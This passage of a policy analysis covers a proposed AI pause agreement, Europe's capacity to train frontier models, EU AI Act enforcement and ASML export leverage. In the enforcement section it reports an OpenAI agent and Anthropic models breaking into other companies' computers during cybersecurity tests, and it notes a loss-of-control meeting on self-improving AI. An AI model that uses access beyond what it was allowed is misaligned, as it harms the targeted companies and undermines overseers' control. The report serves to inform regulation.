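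Finke therefore recommends deciding later. The agreement would last five years, and the members would set up a new organisation at the start to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose four months because no one has built a frontier data centre in less time, so members could react if an outsider began to catch up.

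A member that leaves openly is less dangerous than one that cheats secretly, because the other members know about it from the first day. The greater danger may come when everyone restarts. If compute kept doubling every six months, there would be about 1,000 times as much after five years. Finke would raise the limit gradually so that this compute did not all become available at once, but members would have to keep trusting one another as the limit rose.

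### Testing Plan A's five years

Plan A's pause, from 2035 to 2040, looks too long by Gan's test. In his main example, cooperation would fail in the summer of 2036, or early in 2037 with matched safety research. Planning a longer pause doesn't help. In a version of the model with slower AI progress, doubling the planned pause from three years to six left the last workable date at month 19.1. Extended further, his equation implies that a follower that cheated after four years would need only about two months to catch up.

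Gan assumes that the follower cheats with its entire research programme. Under Plan A, however, inspectors would already be in the declared data centres, so a cheat could use only hidden chips. Plan A estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent untraced.

Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so 1.5 percent of the chips would do research at about 12 percent of the usual speed. Research capacity doubles every year, so it would take three years to make up the difference. This would move the cut-off from month 18.9 to about month 55, only five months before the scheduled restart. A cheat would not have time to catch up before then, so Plan A would pass.

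Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from public records that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or roughly 5 percent, may be untraceable. If that share stayed hidden, cooperation would fail around month 45, with more than a year of the pause left. A hidden project could also go faster by using all its chips for research instead of serving customers. But if inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden stock would not grow and the pause could last longer.

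The calculation also leaves Gan's price for monitoring unchanged, although a small secret laboratory would be harder to find than a national programme. If the price doubled, the cut-off would come around month 30 instead of month 55. Plan A aims not to rely on a long pause. Astral Codex Ten explains that the agreement might collapse for political reasons, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did, and that dangerous AI might one day need no more hardware than a university owns. According to Plan A, a hidden project would need more than a decade to become decisive, and the work on alignment should be finished before then.

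## Whether Europe, alone or with partners, can train frontier models

A deal between the United States and China would cover only two of the places where someone might train a frontier model. Whether Europe becomes another depends on chips, money, electricity and skilled people. Europe has plenty of skilled people and enough electricity, but it has only about 4 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its governments have committed much less money than they have announced.

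### Europe's inputs

| Input | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute | About 4 percent | 72 percent | About 10 percent |
| Private AI investment | About $50 billion in a decade | $286 billion in 2025 alone | $12.4 billion in 2025, without much of the state-directed money |
| A large public programme | Up to €10 billion for AI gigafactories | $5 billion for the Genesis Mission | $47 billion for a chip fund |
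| Electricity generated per year | About 2,800 TWh | About 4,500 TWh | Over 10,000 TWh |

The figures come from different years and sources, so they show only rough proportions. The European share of compute is from Calcara and Bosticco (2025) and is consistent with Batista Cabanas and Heinz's estimate that the United States has 17 times Europe's AI supercomputing capacity.

Calcara and Bosticco put the EU's public AI computers at about 57,000 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI), spread over many sites. The sites use different makes of chip, so it is hard to move work between them. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER, in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. But that ranking measures scientific computing and leaves out most companies' AI clusters. JUPITER has about 24,000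 Nvidia chips and less than 2 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Some of the biggest AI sites in Europe serve American companies. Microsoft and the British company Nscale are expanding a campus in Sines, Portugal, from 12,600 chips to more than 66,000 of a newer type, according to Kilo's *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*. That is more chips than the EU's entire public fleet has.

Electricity is a smaller problem than people often suggest. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would use about 0.3 percent of the EU's electricity. European industry pays far more for power than American industry does, but if a European site paid €100 per megawatt-hour and an American one €50, the difference would be about €440 million a year, while the chips for such a site cost tens of billions. Connecting the site to the grid is a bigger problem and can add years. But Bottin, Nguyen and colleagues find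 in *Tech Sovereignty Package, part 2* that Europeans accept new data centres more readily than Americans do.

Europe also trains enough researchers. Batista Cabanas and Heinz report that the EU has about 30 percent more AI professionals per head than the United States, or roughly 1.7 times as many in total. But three out of four Europeans who go to the United States for a doctorate in AI stay there for at least five years. Better funding attracts them, so Europe loses researchers partly because it lacks money.

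### Mistral as a test case

Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, is the best evidence of what a European company can do with these inputs. ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025 for about 11 percent of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. Mistral's largest investment came in September 2026, when it raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the South Korean company Samsung led the round and a fund backed by the European Commission co-led it.

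Mistral released its newest model, Large 4, as a preview on 6 October and published the weights later that month. The model has a trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion at a time. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. The cluster had the computing power of about 9,500 H100s, less than 1 percent of that of Colossus 2. Training took roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026), which also reports that the company's science team has grown from three people to about 300.

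The result is impressive for that much hardware. The preview scored 38 points on Artificial Analysis's main index, the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China. It still trailed open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version in which 60 percent of the tests are private or have secret answers. Large 4 fell from 38 to 25 points, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 (Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026)). Eleven other open or soon-to-be-open models lost a similar amount, so the drop doesn't show that Mistral in particular had trained for the tests. The best model with published weights at the time scored 32, and Moonshot's Kimi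 K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out, scored 55.

Those scores are for the preview, and the released version is better, at least at coding. After three more weeks of training, its score on one test of work in a computer terminal rose from 28 to 41 percent. Mistral reports that the model also tied with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for first place among open models on Artificial Analysis' coding index, while using 47 percent less text per task. But the comparison leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro. In blind tests, human graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code over Large 4's in 78 percent of cases.

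Mistral's other strength is computer security, where its model came third among the open models Mistral listed. On one test, which asks a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it, the preview scored 82 percent, while several leading American models scored close to zero because they refuse the task, though they could probably do much of it. Mistral's model is still useful to a hospital or bank that needs to test its own defences and cannot use a model that refuses.

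Large 4 depends less on foreign companies than Mistral's earlier history suggests. Mistral offers a version that it runs entirely itself under European law. But it also sells through Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and Brookings notes its growing reliance on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. If Washington blocked chip sales to Mistral, the company could keep serving its customers with the chips it already owns, but it would soon struggle to train competitive new models.

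### Announced, adopted and committed

The EU already funds 19 "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers. Its next step is to build "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. Member states adopted a legal basis for these in January 2026, and on 30 July the European Commission asked for bids to build as many as seven (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

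The headline cost is €30 billion, of which the EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors would have to provide the rest. Stan's article puts the money committed at about €1 billion. Kilo, a software company that sells a tool for switching between AI models, reports €4.12 billion in EU money under the January law, capped at 17 percent of the cost of each site. The two figures may cover different things, such as money already available and money that a later budget has to supply. Either way, most of the €30 billion depends on decisions that governments and investors have not made.

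The Commission launched its InvestAI initiative in February 2025 with the aim of mobilising €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. Brookings notes that the public contribution has since fallen, and expects the first sites to open around the middle of 2028.

| Plan | Status | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AI factories | 19 funded | Public |
| AI gigafactories | Legal basis adopted, bidding opened in July 2026 | €30 billion hoped for, of which €1–4 billion has firm backing |
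| InvestAI | Announced in 2025 | €200 billion to be mobilised, largely from private investors |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposed in June 2026 | Would influence existing public purchasing |
| Chips Act 2.0 | Proposed in June 2026 | Depends on the final law and later budgets |

The last two are proposals in the Technological Sovereignty Package, which the Commission presented in June 2026. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on them. The Cloud and AI Development Act would have public bodies consider more than price when they buy cloud and AI services. According to Bottin and colleagues, the package favours European suppliers indirectly, for example by giving weight to control over data and protection from foreign laws, but does not require public bodies to buy European.

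Public purchasing could matter more than the gigafactories. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so moving 1 percent of that to European cloud and AI companies would bring them €20 billion in revenue a year, twice the total public money for the gigafactories. But Brookings doubts that the current draft would change what officials buy.

Chips Act 2.0 would revise a 2023 law that aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach that target. Even if the new law does better, the gigafactories will run on American chips until Europe has an independent supply chain for advanced chips, which Kilo thinks would take seven to ten years.

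### The cost of keeping up

How much would Europe have to spend to own a cluster as large as the biggest American one? A rough estimate needs five assumptions:

1. The cluster starts at the size of Colossus 2, and a current chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, so Europe needs 600,000 chips.
2. Each chip costs €43,000 including its share of the building. This is the gigafactory budget (€30 billion) divided by 700,000 chips.
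3. The largest cluster doubles in size every nine months, the rate at which Epoch AI finds new AI capacity is growing.
4. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 percent a year, the rate that Calcara and Bosticco report for hardware.
5. Europe keeps its old chips and buys only what it needs to catch up again each December.

| Date | Size of the largest cluster, in H100s | Europe's bill |
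|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1.5 million | €26 billion |
| December 2027 | 3.8 million | €27 billion |
| December 2028 | 9.5 million | €48 billion |

The total is about €101 billion, ten times the public money promised for gigafactories. It would be €48 billion if the largest cluster doubled only every 18 months, and about €200 billion if chips cost twice as much. The higher chip price is quite plausible, since an H200, an older and less powerful chip, costs about €26,000, excluding the data centre. None of these totals includes salaries or electricity.

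A laboratory can start with less money if it rents its computers. Anthropic spent about €8 billion in total in 2025, so the €10 billion would have funded a comparable European company for a little over a year. But the cost of competing has been rising quickly.

The gigafactories would be less useful for training frontier models than their total budget implies. Under the same assumptions, the largest American cluster would have the computing power of six million H100s by mid-2028. If the full €30 billion arrived and all of it went into hardware at 2028 prices, Europe would get the equivalent of about three million H100s split among seven sites, so each site would have about a fourteenth of the computing power of the largest American cluster. Training across distant sites may not work for frontier models, and start-ups, universities and manufacturers would also want time on the machines.

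Spreading the sites across member states helps win political support. Brookings describes member states competing over where the computers will go, whose company will lead and who will pay. But a government that wanted a frontier model would put nearly all the chips in one place and give one laboratory control of them. The current plan is better suited to helping many European companies use and adapt AI.

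Europe could afford much more. €101 billion is about 5 percent of what its public authorities spend on purchases in a year. Raising it would be difficult because the EU's long-term budget needs the agreement of every member state, and any large new joint borrowing would probably face court challenges. The EU is also due to start repaying its pandemic debt in 2028. Even if governments raised the money, they might fail to catch up, just as Meta has failed.

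### The cost of following

Staying somewhat behind the frontier is much cheaper. At an assumed rental price of €4 per chip-hour, two months on 3,800 chips would cost about €22 million. Denain and Wu found that final training runs use 10 to 23 percent of a developer's research compute, so the total with experiments and failed attempts would be €95–220 million. Employing 300 researchers at €400,000 each would add €120 million, bringing the cost of a model like Large 4 to roughly €200–350 million.

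Europe could save most of the initial training by starting from someone else's open weights. Large 4's last three weeks of improvement would have cost at most €8 million at the same rental price. A public fallback laboratory might have this annual budget:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting models | Ten rounds at €8 million | €80 million |
| Staff | 300 people at €400,000 | €120 million |
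| Chips to run the models | 20,000, replaced every four years | €215 million |
| Electricity | 40 megawatts at €100 per megawatt-hour | €35 million |
| Total | | €450 million |

The biggest uncertainty is how many chips essential services would need in an emergency. Even if they needed five times as many, the total cost would be only about €1.5 billion a year.

Open models trail the best closed ones by about three months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. If a European laboratory needed another two months to adapt and check a new open model, it would be about five months behind on public tests and ten to twelve on private ones. Six months is therefore roughly the best case, and a cautious government should plan for twelve.

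The plan also assumes that others will keep publishing their weights, but Beijing might stop Chinese companies from doing so. Even published weights can be unavailable to Europeans, as when Meta's licence for Llama 4 excluded companies based in the EU. Kilo adds that companies often train the models they release on the outputs of larger models they keep private. Anyone who has only the smaller model can adapt it but cannot use the same method to make its successor.

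If the supply of new open weights stopped, a laboratory that only adapted models would fall a month further behind every month, and Europe would have to train its own from scratch. Buying a cluster as large as the leader's was six months ago would cost about €16 billion at today's prices, and one as large as the leader's a year ago would cost about €10 billion. Good engineering could greatly reduce the cost, as Moonshot has shown with its models. That is a good reason for Europe to keep Mistral, or a company like it, training models from scratch even while free Chinese models are better.

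### What partners would add

| Partner | Main contribution | Who would decide how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Researchers and government experts in AI testing | London, though Google DeepMind answers to its American parent |
| Canada | Researchers and hydroelectric power | Ottawa, the provinces and private companies |
| Japan | Robotics, factory data and chip materials | The government and a consortium of companies |
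| South Korea | Memory chips, AI models and a large order of Nvidia chips | Mostly Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver |
| India | Engineers and a market of over 1.4 billion people | New Delhi and private companies |

South Korea would add the most. Its companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In April, Calcara reported that the country's chip production was sold out for the next two to three years. The Korean science ministry says the country produced eight of the world's notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips, over four times as many as in the EU's public fleet, though only about 50,000 are for the government. According to Kilo, Seoul announced a plan in July 2026 for at least $880 billion of investment in chip factories, data centres and robotics.

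Japan's main project is Noetra, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested. It plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips and aims to produce a model that handles many kinds of data around fiscal year 2028, followed by one for robots around 2030. Japan can contribute factory records that American chatbot companies do not have. Companies could train a shared model on these records without the raw data leaving the factories.

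If South Korea's order, Noetra's planned cluster and the EU's public machines were all in one place, they would have a little over half the power of Colossus 2, enough to train a strong model. But they belong to dozens of owners who bought them for other purposes. The partners would have more computing power than Europe alone, but nearly all the important chips come from Nvidia, so they would be just as exposed to an American export ban.

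The United Kingdom, Canada and India would do less to close the gap in compute. By late 2025 India had about 38,000 subsidised AI chips, shared by developers across a very large country. Canada has cheap, clean electricity, but that helps only once someone has paid for the chips. Britain's most valuable AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, already trains frontier models, but the British government can't simply assign it to a European project.

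Brookings recommends that members receive access in proportion to what they contribute. Major spending would require a large majority but not unanimity, so that no single country could dominate or block the project, and engineers would make the technical decisions. This is a sensible way to run a shared industrial project, but it may be too slow for a frontier laboratory, which has to reassign chips between experiments every week, unless governments give its director a multi-year budget and do not interfere in how it is used.

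Brookings estimates that even an effort limited to industrial and physical AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national schemes could provide only tens of billions. Partners can share that cost, but they will expect some of the factories, data centres and jobs in return.

### The Gulf as a third pole

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia may build large AI clusters sooner than Europe. They have money, cheap energy and rulers who can approve a site quickly. Abu Dhabi is building a campus planned for five gigawatts, with OpenAI as a partner in the first gigawatt. If completed, the campus could hold more computing power than all seven gigafactories. In November 2025, the United States approved the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42, an Emirati company, and HUMAIN, a Saudi one, with a limit of 35,000 chips for each.

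These projects give Washington a great deal of control. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 required G42 to stop using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American licences also restrict who may use the chips. The Gulf states could become rich and influential hosts for American AI without being able to offer an alternative to it. Their own models, such as Abu Dhabi's Falcon, have not kept up with the frontier.

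Gulf money could also help European developers. Mistral has announced a collaboration with HUMAIN. But a European company that moved its training to the Gulf to avoid slow grid connections would depend on an authoritarian government as well as on Washington. Calcara warns that data centres have become military targets and that a conflict around the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt energy supplies.

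### Which alternatives Europe could afford

The EU cannot build an equal competitor at its present level of spending. Large 4 scores 25 on an index where the best Chinese model scores 55, and the first gigafactories are about 18 months away. A coalition with South Korea and Japan could finance a serious attempt, but it would need a much larger budget, a single site and reliable access to American chips. A European breakthrough in training methods could change this estimate, which assumes that capability will keep depending on ever larger clusters.

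Europe can afford a fallback now. It would cost €450 million a year, which the public money promised for gigafactories could cover for more than 20 years. Mistral already runs a model on European soil without an American cloud, so governments would mainly have to pay for spare capacity and practise switching to it. The fallback would be good enough for much office work, translation and routine programming, but a twelve-month lag could be dangerous in cyber defence.

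Europe has a better chance of building a different kind of AI than of matching the American and Chinese frontier models, because reliable control of a power grid or a factory doesn't require the world's largest computing cluster. Noetra and Europe's industrial companies have data that would help. But timing is a problem, because Noetra's model for robots is due around 2030 and Chinese companies are already selling robots in large numbers.

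A bargaining bloc would need the least computing power of the four. Its strength would come from things American and Chinese developers can't easily get elsewhere, including South Korean memory chips, Dutch lithography machines and access to the European market.

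## What European law and supply-chain leverage can achieve

The European market and Dutch lithography machines could give Europe some say over AI models it did not build. The AI Act already sets conditions that foreign developers must meet to enter the market. No European government has yet withheld lithography machines to put pressure on the United States.

### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

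The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the basic duties, which are to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", must also look for and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, assistance with biological weapons and loss of control.

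| Duty | Closed models | Open models without systemic risk | All models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protecting the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Mistral's Large 4 is probably above that threshold, since two months of training on the equivalent of 9,500 H100s comes to about 2 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is below it. The model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text) with 32 billion parameters active at a time, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token.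 Yet the Kimi K2 Thinking version scored within about five points of GPT-5. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list of models with systemic risk, but it has to justify each case.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer following the Code must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who provides assurance. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

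Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

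### What the Omnibus delayed

The EU has postponed much of the AI Act, but not its rules for frontier models. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus. The package postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the package also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

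The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it and order a company to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice", but it can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

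### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores a request can get a second one, and then a fine.

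The hardest case so far arose last summer, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's computers and Anthropic's models broke into those of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reported that both developers told the Commission before they told the public. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found their documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Office asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

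It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents, and a court may have to decide. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Constantin that this means it does not cover the tests. The Commission could point out that the exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, and that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that arise from "development" as well as from sale and use.

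The Act has a bigger gap for models that a company uses only internally. Its preamble says that such models may not count as on the market. An AI system that helps to design its successor could therefore stay largely outside the law, even though Amodei called for a slowdown because of this use of AI. European officials are aware of the problem. The Act's Scientific Panel, 60 experts chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, held a special meeting in October on loss of control, monitoring and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

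In September, a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, no fine or recall under these rules was publicly known. The procedure for fines was still in draft in October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

The AI Office is also small. In July it had 145 staff, including 38 on its safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. Mistral, which is much smaller than the American companies the office supervises, has about 300 people in its science team alone. In November, three civil-society groups complained in an open letter that the toughest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, such as how much computing power a company has used.

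### Whether the rules change conduct abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies often follow EU rules worldwide because it is easier than making separate products. The effect should be strong for rules about training, since a developer trains one model for all markets. It should be weaker for rules about release, because a company can launch later in Europe than elsewhere.

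The best evidence that European law has had an effect is that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the break-ins before the public knew. The safety frameworks that the Code requires are weaker evidence, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their own by May 2024. Training summaries are evidence against an effect, since many developers have published only sketchy ones or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Companies seem most willing to comply where the rules require something they already do, and least willing where disclosure could help competitors or copyright lawyers.

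Some companies have also delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. In 2024, Meta withheld models that handle images as well as text, blaming unpredictable European regulation. These decisions show that a developer can choose to treat Europe separately. They are not evidence that the new rules drive models away, because they came before the AI Office had enforcement powers and Google's was about privacy.

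The same law applies to Chinese developers, but they have fewer obligations if their models are open and below the threshold. The Commission could stop Moonshot from offering Kimi through its own service in Europe, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. The Commission may not want to act against Moonshot, since Europe's cheapest fallback depends on open Chinese models.

### Whether EU law could slow the frontier

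The Act does not limit how capable a model may be. It could slow development indirectly if the Commission insisted on more safety work before release and developers held the model back worldwide until they had done it. But if Europe provides a fifth of a developer's revenue and the Commission demands three extra months of testing, delaying the model only in Europe would put a fifth as much revenue at risk as delaying it worldwide. The developer would probably release the model elsewhere first and start work on the next one.

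Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) similarly criticises American controls, arguing that restricting a model just before release does not slow frontier development. A rule that applied during training would do more, but the EU would have to enforce it in American data centres.

EU law would not move much frontier development elsewhere either, because very little of it takes place in Europe. Mistral is the main exception, but it could not avoid the Act by training in the Gulf, because the Act would still apply to any model it sold in the EU. Strict rules could delay Mistral's models or make them more expensive, but they would do the same to its competitors' models.

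Strict enforcement could also bring American retaliation. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Officials who want to fine OpenAI have to consider the effect on tariffs and perhaps on American troops in Europe. But if they do nothing, companies will stop taking the threat of fines seriously.

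The EU's rules would have much more effect if the United States adopted similar ones, because no large developer can delay its American release for long. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees this as a chance to discuss global rules with Congress, though she expects the discussions to take time. Trump could still veto any bill Congress passes.

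### Waiting for Mythos

While the EU was preparing to supervise American models, it could not get access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. When Anthropic launched the model in April 2026, it gave access only to about 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies, and later added British financial institutions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank asked for access too, because Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks use.

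OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic took longer, and reportedly turned down an invitation to the European Parliament because it came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). In early June, after four or five meetings and a trip to San Francisco by Commission officials, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The two sides were still discussing how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. They had not finished when the US government barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June.

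Brussels then also had to negotiate with the White House (The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026)). Washington first restored access for a group of trusted American organisations, then lifted the order on 30 June. ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September, about three months after the first partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)). By then the agency had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Neither Anthropic nor the EU has published the terms of ENISA's access, so it is unclear whether the agency may share its findings with national agencies and banks, or how easily Anthropic could end the arrangement.

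Three months is a long time in computer security because, as Barczentewicz argues in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, defenders have to find flaws before attackers get a model that can find them too. By the time ENISA began its tests, Zhipu's openly available GLM-5.3 could already build complete cyberattacks, as Mythos Preview had done in April.

The Next Web wrote in June that the AI Act could not make an American company share its best model. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access for an evaluation. This power may have encouraged Anthropic to finish the deal, although the company had made its offer before the power existed. An evaluation lets officials judge how dangerous a model is, but it does not entitle a bank to use the model to repair its software. A developer that had never offered the model in the EU could also argue that the Act did not apply.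 If the US government forbade access again, an American company would almost certainly comply.

IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order was not aimed at Europe, but Europe still lost access. To prevent another cut-off, Europe would need influence over the American government as well as Anthropic.

### ASML as leverage

ASML's EUV machines are the obvious source of such influence. TSMC needs them to make Nvidia's best chips. Inside each machine, a laser hits tiny drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss guide the light onto a patterned plate and then onto the silicon. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and costs roughly €200 million or more.

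The Dutch government, not the EU, decides on ASML's export licences. Reuters reported in 2020 that the Dutch had given ASML a licence in 2018 to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Under American pressure, the government did not renew the licence when it lapsed in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine. Since 2023 the Netherlands has also restricted exports of some of the more advanced older-generation machines. The United States also has a good deal of control over exports, because ASML makes the light source in San Diego and American export rules can cover foreign products that contain American parts or technology. If the Netherlands withheld machines from American chipmakers, the United States could withhold the parts that ASML needs to build them.

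Withholding new machines would also work slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the ones they have. Refusing spare parts and repairs would hurt sooner, and ASML can reportedly switch off its machines in Taiwan remotely. But many of the most important machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so Europe would hurt potential partners to put pressure on Washington. It would also cut the supply of chips to Mistral and Europe's own gigafactories.

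The EU has a law for such disputes, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which has been in force since December 2023. It allows a large majority of member states to approve trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to force a change in policy. But the procedure can take about six months, and the American order lasted 18 days.

A country that Europe puts pressure on can retaliate quickly, as a smaller dispute with China showed. In September 2025, the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The United States could do far more damage, since Europe depends on it for cloud computing, AI chips and defence.

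Barczentewicz proposes a less hostile kind of leverage. If Europe built enough data centres for American companies to serve American customers from them, cutting Europe off would also hurt Americans. This would make Washington more cautious, but building the data centres would take years and depend on faster permits and grid connections. They would also do little to stop an order like the one in June, which Washington issued even though the order shut out American users.

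Europe's leverage through ASML is most credible as a deterrent against a long and deliberate cut-off, because Europe would then have less to lose by retaliating. CFG recommends that the EU first map who depends on whom in the chip industry and coordinate its members' decisions. Without that, the Netherlands would face American pressure largely alone.

The Dutch licences could also help bring about a slowdown. If the United States offered China relief from chip controls in return for limits on AI, some of the most valuable relief would be access to lithography machines, whose export the Netherlands would have to approve. That would give Europeans grounds to join the negotiations without threatening anyone.

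### Europe as a neutral inspector

CFG's idea that Europe could help verify an American-Chinese agreement depends on Beijing trusting Europeans. The EU is a member of Pax Silica, and the Dutch are helping to keep advanced chip-making machines out of China, so Beijing would have good reason to suspect that European inspectors would share what they saw with Washington.

The inspectors might not have to be neutral if each side chose some of them. The 1953 Korean War armistice, to which China was a party, set up a commission of four countries. The American-led side chose Sweden and Switzerland, and North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. A balanced team like this can make inspections acceptable, but it can't make a government cooperate. Inspections in the South ended in 1956, after the American-led command complained that the North was obstructing them.

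Equipment has an advantage over human inspectors because both sides can take it apart to check how it works. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on a device to check whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium without revealing anything else about the warhead. They built it jointly so that neither had to trust the other's design. Europe could build similar trust in equipment for verifying AI agreements by publishing its designs and inviting American and Chinese engineers to try to fool the devices. If both failed, it would matter much less that the equipment was European.

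ASML could help too, because it knows where it has installed its machines. Inspectors could use its records to identify factories capable of making advanced AI chips, including Chinese factories that use its older equipment. The records would not cover machines that China builds itself, so they would become less complete as China builds more of them.

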